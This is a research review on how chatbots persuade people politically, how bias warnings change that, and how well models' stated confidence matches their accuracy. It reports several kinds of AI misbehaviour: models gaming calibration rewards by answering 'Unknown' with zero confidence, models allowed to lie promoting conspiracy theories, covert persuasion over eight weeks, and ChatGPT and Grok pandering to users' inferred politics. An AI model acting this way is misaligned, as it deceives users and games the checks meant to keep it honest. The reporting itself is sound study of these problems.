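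Doing research also moved people's opinions in a progressive direction, again by about the same amount with a chatbot as with a search engine. Without the search-engine group for comparison, researchers could easily have mistaken this shift for the effect of a biased chatbot.

In a follow-up with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction detectably changed how much people learned. This is weak evidence about persuasion, because the effects of arguing for and against a statement would largely cancel out in the average, but it suggests that people can still learn facts from a chatbot told to flatter or persuade them.

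Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026), in *Learning Through Dialogue*, analysed 397 conversations about political issues between 152 people and a chatbot tutor. When more of the chatbot's text was explanation, people came away more confident, and signs of their own reflection accounted for only part of this. Explanation was linked to greater knowledge only through the user's own mental effort, which the researchers inferred from the words people typed. The data are correlational, but they fit Batista's worry that a voter may finish a conversation with a chatbot more confident without having learned much.

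### When the chatbot seems to side with the other party

People's politics affect whose advice they take, even when the advice has nothing to do with politics. Marks and colleagues (2019) let participants learn how well other people sorted geometric shapes into categories and what those people thought about political questions. Participants then chose whom to consult about the shapes, with money at stake. They overrated the shape-sorting ability of people who shared their politics, chose to hear from them, and were more influenced by them, even when they had good reason not to be.

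Users can believe that a chatbot leans towards a political party, and DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested how much this matters. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, or that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. Another was that rent control has a positive effect on "the amount and quality of affordable housing", which is close to the question economists answered in the 2012 poll.

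Participants chose between the misconception and the economists' view, then rated their agreement with their choice from 0 to 4. ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) then tried to persuade them of the economists' view over three exchanges. Its instructions were to be as persuasive as possible without making up evidence. Afterwards, participants answered the question again.

The experiment randomly split participants into four equal groups that differed in what they saw just before the conversation. The first group saw nothing. The second read a general notice that AI systems can be biased and are not a definitive source on contested issues. In the third, Republicans read that ChatGPT's training data leaned left, and Democrats read that it leaned right. The fourth read the same warning as the third, along with some facts about Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump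 to Hitler and had given money to Democrats, and saw a photograph of him with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and saw a photograph of him with Trump. All the facts and photographs were genuine.

| Shown before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the misconception | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | – |
| General notice about bias | about 1.2 | none detectable |
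| Warning of a lean to the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| Same warning, with details about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The strong warning, designed to make the chatbot look like a political opponent, reduced its average effect by 28% (margin of error 16% to 40%), which left nearly three quarters of the effect in place. The warning also cut the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34.4% to 22.1%. A reversal meant going from at least moderate agreement to none, or to the economists' side.

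DiGiuseppe and Robison examined whether people who distrust an advisor stop listening or argue. They had another model read the transcripts in pairs and judge which person was more argumentative and which more dismissive. People who had seen the strong warning wrote more and argued more, and showed little sign of disengaging or dismissing the chatbot. Afterwards, they were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

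The warning that the chatbot sided with the other party may have made it less persuasive by giving people a reason to argue with it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. Many thought of an AI's position as fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* similarly reports that people were more open to opposing political views when they believed an AI had written the message.

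Elga would allow participants, in principle, to discount the chatbot, since a person who thinks an advisor is wrong about many related questions needn't treat it as an equal. But participants of both parties talked to the same model with the same instructions, and only the label differed, so the two warnings can't both have been good guides to how much to trust it.

The warnings reduced persuasion whether or not the misconception matched the respondent's own party. This is odd, because a Republican who favours rent control and has just read that ChatGPT leans left should, if anything, be impressed when it argues against rent control, which a left-leaning source would not be expected to do. Participants seem to have discounted whatever ChatGPT said instead of correcting for the direction of its supposed lean. This held for strong and weak partisans, and for people who had trusted AI beforehand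 as well as those who had not.

Warnings that don't mention a party generally have less effect. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, reports an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which policy messages moved opinion by almost 10 points, whether they were labeled as written by an AI or by a human expert. In *Just the Facts* (2026), telling people that a chatbot would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect on their belief in conspiracy theories. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr halved a chatbot's influence by revealing its instructions, but those instructions included an order to conceal its purpose. Warnings seem to work only when they give people a reason to think the chatbot is against them or hiding something, not when they merely disclose that it is a machine or that it is trying to persuade them.

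### Left-leaning and right-leaning fact-checkers

Political alignment mattered much less in the two experiments in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026). The researchers built two fact-checking chatbots on GPT-5.1. One searched only left-leaning news outlets and had instructions to reflect a left-leaning outlook, and the other was its right-leaning counterpart. Both had to cite independent fact-checkers such as Snopes where possible. Participants knew which kinds of outlet each chatbot used, and most could tell which way it leaned.

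Across the two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, asked a chatbot about each headline, and then rated their trust again. In the first experiment, participants used each of the two chatbots for four headlines, while in the second they chose one chatbot. The chatbots began each reply with a verdict, and this table shows the average change in trust that followed.

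| Chatbot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| "True", correctly | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| "True", wrongly | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| "False", correctly | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| "False", wrongly | −0.96 | −1.02 |

When the chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, people's trust in the headline fell at least as much as when it correctly called a false headline false. This was partly because people trusted the true headlines more to begin with, so their ratings had further to fall. When the chatbot wrongly called a false headline true, trust rose less than when it correctly called a true headline true, even though the false headlines started with lower ratings and had more room to rise. People therefore resisted the chatbot's errors a little when it called false headlines true, and hardly at all when it called true headlines false.

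Following these chatbots is sensible for someone with nothing else to go on, even though they sometimes make mistakes. They labelled between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the chatbot and the kind of headline, and they normally cited at least three sources. Giving the same trust to a less accurate chatbot would be more dangerous.

A chatbot's effect on false headlines did not depend on how far its politics seemed from the participant's. For true headlines, this distance mattered only when the headline itself was politically distant (roughly, good news for the other side). When the chatbot correctly called such a headline true, trust rose less if the chatbot seemed distant and more if it seemed moderate.

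In the second experiment, politics had a larger influence on which chatbot people asked. Most liberals (89%) and moderates (75%) chose the left-leaning one, while most conservatives (64%) chose the right-leaning one. Those conservatives gave up a little accuracy, since the right-leaning chatbot recognised 80–86% of true headlines and the left-leaning one 88–91%.

Several differences between the studies could explain why these results differ from those of DiGiuseppe and Robison. Nobody warned He and colleagues' participants that a chatbot was biased against them. They also judged reports of recent events, about which few people have a settled view, while DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants were defending beliefs they already held. A verdict with links to several sources is also harder to dispute than an argument about whether trade deficits cause job losses. Because the studies differed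 in all these ways at once, we can only guess which difference matters most.

### How far a persuasive chatbot moves opinion

The largest shifts in opinion come from experiments in which the chatbot is told to persuade and the participant has agreed to a conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, then had a text conversation with a human or an AI who argued for it. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted about a non-political topic. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary people recruited online to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. All except the ordinary people competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

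| Persuader | Average shift in agreement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13–14 |

For the coaching, the debaters spent about eight hours using a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

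The AI seems to have won because it wrote so much more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable factual claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. *Just the Facts* also supports this explanation. The researchers tested several changes to a chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories, and only an instruction to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument clearly made it less effective.

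Most of the effect fades. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is small enough that it could be due to chance. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36–42% of the effect remained after one month.

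Voters' preferences between candidates can be harder to shift than opinions on a single policy. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* describes an experiment before the 2024 American presidential election in which voters talked with a chatbot for about six minutes. Trump supporters who talked to a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved almost four points in her favour, and Harris supporters moved just over two points towards Trump. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. Even small shifts can be impressive in politics, where most messages have very little effect. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, which covers 19,145 participants, found that models from four companies were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

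The effect of a chatbot arguing for what someone already thinks is less clear. In the presidential experiment, a chatbot that argued for the voter's preferred candidate strengthened that preference. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations on housing, immigration and economic policy could lower people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but finds no sign that they could raise it. Both results may be right, because preferring a candidate is different from being confident in an opinion. Neither experiment tested the kind of chatbot that worries Batista, one that agrees with the user without being told to argue for a position.

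### When the conversation is not a debate

In ordinary life, people mostly talk to chatbots about things other than politics. To account for this, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

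Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. (The 21 points can't be compared directly with the AI's 13 or 14 points in the contest with debaters. They refer to the share of people on one side of a question, while the others refer to average movement along a scale.)

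Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. That seems right for a chatbot that waits for its subject to come up, but the argument is less reassuring when people raise the subject themselves, as the tenant does when she asks about rent control.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) makes a broader version of the same argument. If AI systems were as persuasive in the world as they are in experiments, campaigns and intelligence agencies should by now be getting visible results from them. Tadepalli finds no evidence of such results. This is suggestive, but a shift of a point or two in public opinion would be hard to detect and even harder to trace to a chatbot.

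Even an accurate answer to a neutral question can shift readers' political views slightly. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports an experiment, published in *PNAS Nexus*, in which 1,912 Americans read summaries of the Seattle general strike of 1919 and of student protests in 1968. They then gave their views on related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Readers of Wikipedia's entries averaged 3.47, and readers of GPT-4o's summaries averaged 3.57.

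The difference between the two sources is a tenth of a point on a scale that spans four points. The researchers attribute it to a liberal bias in the model, but the comparison alone can't establish that Wikipedia's version was neutral. Daniel Karell, one of the researchers, thinks well-known events such as the September 11 attacks would probably have produced no effect, because people have already made up their minds about them.

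Openly one-sided answers have a larger effect on attitudes, at least on unfamiliar subjects. In *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), people used an AI search tool to read about ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates by preference. Their attitudes depended strongly on whether the tool's information favoured or opposed the system. A flattering tone had a smaller, separate effect. People who had already heard of ranked-choice voting were less affected by either.

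People may be most open to influence when they have no prior opinion and the AI is doing part of the work. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in estimating cause and effect to analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. On each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists chose the option it favoured 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. The decisions were technical rather than partisan, but like many political questions they had no established correct answer.

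### Advice about giving money away

People lose nothing by changing an opinion, so a stricter test of advice is whether it changes what they do with their money. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* reports an experiment in which participants could donate part of a £97 lottery prize that they might win. They gave an average of £25.80 after talking to an AI, £28.30 after talking to another participant and £30.40 with no advice. The differences could be due to chance, but the experiment can't rule out that the AI made people slightly less generous. Participants nevertheless rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors.

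The advice itself helps to explain why donations didn't change. Nobody had told the AI to raise them. It suggested a sum in 64% of conversations, and the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisors' £35.90. It also endorsed the person's plan, openly or by implication, in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisors. People have little reason to change a plan that their advisor mostly approves of, however convincing they find the advisor.

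Chatbots can persuade people to give money. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* includes a second contest, in which participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. This time the AI was instructed to raise money, by explaining what a donation would achieve. It increased the average gift by 21.3 pence over a control group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the same charity increased it by 6.6 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

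| Chatbot's task | What people decided | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Argue for a policy in one conversation | Agreement, 0–100 | about 13–14 points |
| Argue openly against the user's view, once | Yes-or-no policy question | 21 points |
| Argue covertly for eight weeks, when the topic arose | Yes-or-no policy question | 1 point |
| Summarise historical events | Related opinions, 1–5 | 0.10 points |
| Raise money for a charity | Share of a £1 bonus | 21.3 pence |
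| Discuss a donation, with no side to take | Share of a £97 prize | none detectable |

The chatbots' instructions and the amount of exposure explain these differences better than whether the outcome was an opinion or money. Chatbots had large effects on both opinions and donations when they were instructed to change a decision and had the person's attention, but little or no effect when they had no goal or few chances to persuade. The stakes may matter too, since giving away a few pence of a bonus is easier than giving away half of £97, but the two donation experiments differed in too many ways to separate the effect of the stakes from that of the instructions.

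Effects on opinions also don't reliably predict effects on behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both and found that they can be uncorrelated, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The fact-heavy conversations that change opinions most were less effective at getting people to act. The tenant may still vote for the cap even if a chatbot persuades her that rent control discourages building.

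### Why weaker persuasion is not better judgement

On political subjects, there is little sign that people resist false claims more than true ones. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Making people harder to persuade therefore can't be assumed to protect them, unless persuasive chatbots are usually wrong.

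Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that was allowed to lie and argued either for or against the theory. The model could raise belief as well as lower it, with no consistent advantage for the truth, and people rated the model that promoted conspiracies as more informative. However, arguing against a theory produced more large changes of mind than arguing for it, and later corrections could reverse the harm. Instructing the model to use only accurate information made it far worse at promoting conspiracies.

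If people can't tell true arguments from false ones, a general warning will weaken both. Suppose a chatbot argues for the truth in a share *p* of its conversations, and each conversation moves people by an amount *m* towards whatever it argues for. On average, people then move towards the truth by

$$pm-(1-p)m=(2p-1)m$$

For a chatbot that is right 85% of the time, the average movement toward the truth is 0.70*m*. A warning that cuts all persuasion by 28% lowers this to about 0.50*m*, so people end up further from the truth than they would without the warning. If the chatbot is right only 30% of the time, the same warning helps, because it reduces the average movement in the wrong direction from 0.40*m* to 0.29*m*. A warning that weakened only the false arguments by 28% would raise the figure for the 85% chatbot from 0.70*m* to 0.74*m*. The gain is small because that chatbot makes few false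 arguments.

This sum assumes that moving further towards a true claim is always an improvement, which is false when people become surer than the evidence justifies, as the tenant would if she took an overconfident "90%" at face value. The assumption is reasonable for DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, because their chatbot always argued for the view that most academic economists hold. Anyone who accepts that standard should count the 28% reduction as a loss. If the chatbot had defended the misconceptions instead, the same warning might well have helped.

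Better judgement would mean a larger difference between how people treat good advice and bad. Experimenters can measure this only if the chatbot is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, as in He and colleagues' headline experiments. Most persuasion studies measure only how much people's views change. People who welcome such a change, for example because a chatbot has talked someone out of a conspiracy theory, are also considering only the change. The conversation ended well because the chatbot was arguing for the truth, and the person may have been just as ready to follow it towards a falsehood.

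This arithmetic doesn't apply to the part of the tenant's question that concerns values, because *p* has no meaning there. A warning that led her to argue back might still help her, since explaining her priorities to the chatbot may help her understand her own reasons better, as Hills would want. But she may also just defend her side harder. DiGiuseppe and Robison favour this explanation of how their own participants argued, which they compare to the way partisans interpret evidence to suit their party.

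## Audits of models: whether stated confidence matches accuracy, and whether it shifts with the user

People who can't tell a chatbot's true arguments from its false ones would judge its answers better if it gave the probability that each answer was right, but only if those figures were accurate. To check their accuracy, researchers ask a model many questions with known answers, record its stated confidence in each answer, and compare that confidence with how often the answers are right.

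### Measuring calibration

The most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Auditors sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It states 90% confidence in 50 of them and gets 35 (70%) right, a gap of 0.20. It states 60% confidence in the other 50 and gets 30 (60%) right, so the gap is zero. The error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

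The formula ignores the direction of each gap. If the model had got 40 of the second group right instead of 30, it would have been 20 points overconfident in one group and 20 points underconfident in the other. The calibration error would be 0.20, even though average confidence and overall accuracy would both be 75%. Auditors therefore also report overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy.

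Auditors measure discrimination, which neither figure captures, by pairing each right answer with each wrong one and calculating how often the right one had the higher stated confidence, with ties counting as half. This score, the AUROC, is 0.5 for a model whose confidence carries no information and 1 for one whose confidence is always higher on right answers than on wrong ones. In the earlier example of two perfectly calibrated advisors, A, who always said "75%", scores 0.5, while B, who said either "95%" or "45%", scores 0.82.

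### Hard questions and easy ones

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on six sets of questions, including science trivia, reading comprehension and logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam. The models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time.

This 9-point gap depends heavily on the questions. The models were overconfident on the logic puzzles, where they got 59% right, but nearly all of them were underconfident on the science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did very well. Psychologists have long seen the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It arises when confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

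To vary difficulty without changing the subject, Michael and colleagues asked models to guess the age at which someone would die, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached. The models also gave the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, which the researchers compared with the actual probability from American life tables. The average stated probability was 34% for the 1-year margin, where the actual probability was about 10%, and 81% for the 20-year margin, where it was 92%. Between those two margins, the actual probability rose by 82 percentage points, but stated confidence rose by only 46.

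A user therefore can't correct a chatbot's stated confidence by always subtracting nine points, because that would be too little on hard questions and would increase the error on easy ones.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, did much better on the life-expectancy questions than ordinary chat models. Their average calibration error was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and the actual probability was 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models. The least calibrated model, Claude Haiku 3, had an average stated confidence of 80% when the right figure was 53%.

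The reasoning models were also mostly newer or larger, so this comparison can't show that reasoning caused the improvement. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence because it changed only how much reasoning GPT-5 did before answering. More reasoning improved the calibration of both GPT-5's numerical confidence estimates and its hedges.

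Michael and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o and o3, Gemini 2.5, Claude models from Haiku 3 to Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and R1, and Llama 3.1. Newer models have since replaced these, so the exact figures are out of date. The hard-easy effect may last longer, because any model whose confidence tracks difficulty imperfectly will show it. If so, overconfidence will remain most likely on hard questions, where users most need a warning.

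### The same answer from the model and from the user

A model's stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six openly available models multiple-choice exam questions, each with a proposed answer in either the model's own turn of the conversation or the user's. They then asked the model how likely the answer was to be right.

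When an answer appeared as the model's own, the model's stated confidence in it was 18 percentage points higher on average than when it did not. When the model chose from a scale of phrases running from "very low" to "very high", the gap was equivalent to 27 points. The researchers tested all four answer options for each question, including the three wrong ones, and the extra confidence made calibration worse.

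Knowing one's own reasons, which may be why people favour their own estimates, can't explain this result, because the researchers supplied the answer in both cases and gave no reasons for it. Presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence rating reduced overconfidence without retraining. The largest model in the study had 70 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), so the effect may differ in the largest commercial models. A model may also respond differently to a user with a visible stake in the answer, since the user in this test only submitted an exam answer.

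### Do hedges carry information?

Few people ask a chatbot to state its confidence as a percentage, so they mostly see that confidence in the wording of its answers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes a Columbia Journalism Review test of whether chatbots could identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, used phrases such as "it's possible" in 7.5% of its answers, and never declined to answer.

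Tao and colleagues asked people to rate how confident thousands of hedged sentences sounded, then trained a small program to reproduce those ratings so that they could score hedges numerically. They applied it to models' answers to SimpleQA, a set of short but difficult factual questions. Some prompts contained only the question, while others also told the model to hedge when unsure.

| Model | Calibration error, question alone | Told to hedge | AUROC, question alone | Told to hedge |
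|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Without the instruction, most of these models' wording was a poor guide to whether they were right. The instruction, a single added sentence, greatly changed how Claude Sonnet 4 hedged but barely changed how GPT-5 did. When the researchers asked GPT-5 to give its confidence as a number, its AUROC was 0.72, so it could distinguish right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but its wording didn't reflect this.

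Training can also bring a model's stated confidence closer to its accuracy. Tao and colleagues trained a small model to hedge more on questions where its answers varied more over ten attempts. On a second set of questions, its calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.28 and its AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73. The gains on SimpleQA were much smaller.

These scores assume that "probably" signals the same confidence from a model as from a person. A model might instead follow its own pattern, such as always using "perhaps" for fairly confident answers, and a user could learn that pattern if it were consistent. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for a consistent pattern in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by asking the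 same question repeatedly and counting how many new answers did not contradict the sentence. For each hedge, they averaged this figure over all sentences containing it.

Within one set of questions, the average internal confidence for a hedge predicted a model's internal confidence fairly well, with a typical error of 0.11 for GPT-5. When Liu and Cohan applied the average from one set of questions to another, the error rose to 0.26. Different hedges also had similar averages, so a reader would learn little from which hedge a model used.

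Whether a model hedges at all is more informative than which hedge it picks. In Liu and Cohan's study, the models seemed to rank their hedges in much the same order across tasks, but much of this agreement came from counting "no hedge" as one of the options. Without that option, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for one of the Qwen models.

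Internal confidence in this sense measures only how consistently a model gives the same answer. A model that has absorbed a common misconception may repeat it every time. If its hedges tracked its consistency, it would then state the misconception without a hedge, even though the user needed one. This could happen often on contested questions, because misconceptions about them are widespread in the text that models learn from.

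### Where overconfidence comes from

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident errors to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts in that text, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, and many appear only once. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

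Kalai and colleagues argue that models often guess instead of saying "I don't know" because of how developers grade them in later stages. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than no answer. Of ten popular tests the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. When they asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

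Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model with probability $p$ of being right then expects to score

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score for answering is above zero only if the model's probability of being correct, $p$, is greater than the threshold, $t$. A wrong answer loses one point at a threshold of 50% and nine points at 90%, so a model that is 80% sure should answer at the 50% threshold and abstain at the 90% threshold.

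This explains why models guess, but it doesn't fully explain why they state 88% confidence when asked for a number, because right-or-wrong grading neither rewards nor penalizes that number. Human preferences may be part of the reason. Developers train chatbots on people's choices between answers, often using a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people will like. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which reward models scored plain statements highest and gave hedged ones negative scores. A chatbot trained to score well with such a reward model would learn to stop hedging.

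Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared each of their six models before and after the later training to measure how much harm it does. They first used the probability a model assigned internally to each answer, instead of asking it for a figure. Training to follow instructions raised accuracy by about 4 points and calibration error by about 13. Formatting the question as a chat raised calibration error by almost 3 more.

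When Ulmer and colleagues asked for percentages instead, all six models were again worse calibrated after the training. They cite an earlier study that found the opposite for stated numbers, so the effect may depend on the model or on how researchers ask.

### Why honest reporting scores best under the Brier rule

To train a model to state its confidence honestly, developers need a scoring rule under which honesty is the best policy. The Brier score is one. It penalises each answer by the squared difference between the stated probability $q$ and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the real chance of being right is $p$, the expected penalty is

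$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The second term on the right doesn't depend on the stated confidence, $q$. The first is zero when $q=p$ and positive otherwise, so the expected penalty is always lowest when the stated confidence equals the model's actual chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, the expected penalty is 0.21 for a stated confidence of 70%, 0.25 for 90% and 0.29 for 99%. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

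Some sensible-looking rules don't reward honest reporting. If the penalty were the absolute difference between $q$ and the outcome, rather than the squared difference, the same model's expected penalty would be 0.42 for reporting an honest 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%. Training on this rule would teach the model to exaggerate its confidence.

The Brier score has a loophole of its own if nothing else counts. A model can give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0% confidence and receive no penalty, because its confidence was perfectly accurate. Damani and colleagues therefore proposed giving one point for a right answer and subtracting the Brier penalty. An honest model then expects

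$$p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

This grows with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its real chance of being right. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that Damani and colleagues proved this for a class of proper scoring rules.

Replacing the Brier score with another proper scoring rule can again make a deliberately wrong answer score better than an honest attempt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the Brier penalty can never exceed 1, whereas a logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. Under a logarithmic penalty, a model that honestly reports a 50% chance of being right scores 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19 points on average. It would score zero if it deliberately answered wrongly and reported 0% confidence.

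Damani and colleagues' reward is closely related to Kalai and colleagues' threshold. Suppose an examiner draws $t$ at random, with low thresholds more likely than high ones (a density of $2(1-t)$), and the model answers whenever its stated confidence $q$ exceeds $t$. A right answer then scores $1-(1-q)^2$ on average and a wrong one $-q^2$, exactly the same as under Damani and colleagues' reward. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this link in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*.

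### What happens when developers train this way

Tan and colleagues also trained three small models under different rewards, on mathematics problems and on questions about supplied documents. This table shows how often one of them, Qwen 2.5, answered correctly after the researchers removed two of the documents at random. Questions are harder when relevant documents are missing.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
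|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Right answers minus Brier penalty | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Right answers minus twice the Brier penalty | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Rewarding only right answers produced the most overconfident models. Subtracting the Brier penalty from the reward made Qwen 2.5 well calibrated on one of the mathematics sets, with little loss of accuracy. Results were similar in nearly all the other tests.

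The last two rows show the effect of the loophole. With the Brier penalty alone, the model stopped giving right answers. With the penalty doubled, an honest model scores $p(2p-1)$ points on average, which is negative whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. It can then score higher by giving up, and in some cases the model replied "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. Accuracy fell most, in relative terms, on the hard questions. The doubled penalty had almost no effect on accuracy in one mathematics set but reduced it to nearly zero in the other, so the formula can show that a loophole exists but not whether a model will learn to exploit it in training.

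The models had roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the main commercial chatbots, so these results don't show how well the method works on models that large. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method, starting from the same reward and also using the confidence a model states while it is reasoning.

All these methods need someone to mark each answer right or wrong. Tan and colleagues assume that every question has a well-defined set of correct answers. That assumption is reasonable for mathematics, but many of the tenant's questions about rent control have no such set.

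### Confidence that changes with the user

Most of these audits give the model no information about the person asking, whereas ordinary conversations reveal a good deal about the user. Ulmer and colleagues put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models in different role-plays, such as an employee trying to impress a boss, a suspect under interrogation and a citizen addressing a monarch. Most models seldom used both words and numbers to express uncertainty in a neutral setting, but when addressing a monarch they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both forms. How well their confidence matched their accuracy also varied greatly between roles.

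The role-plays were artificial and used older models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. *AI Pandering* (2026) reports a more realistic audit of ChatGPT and Grok. The researchers had other language models play users with various political outlooks, who discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety over several turns but never stated their ideology outright.

Both chatbots adjusted to the ideology they could infer. They agreed with and validated users according to their outlook, recommended different news sources to them, and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. In 60–90% of conversations, they moved towards the user's initial view. The effect appeared quickly and was strongest for users with extreme views. Sometimes the chatbots also encouraged users to act on those views.

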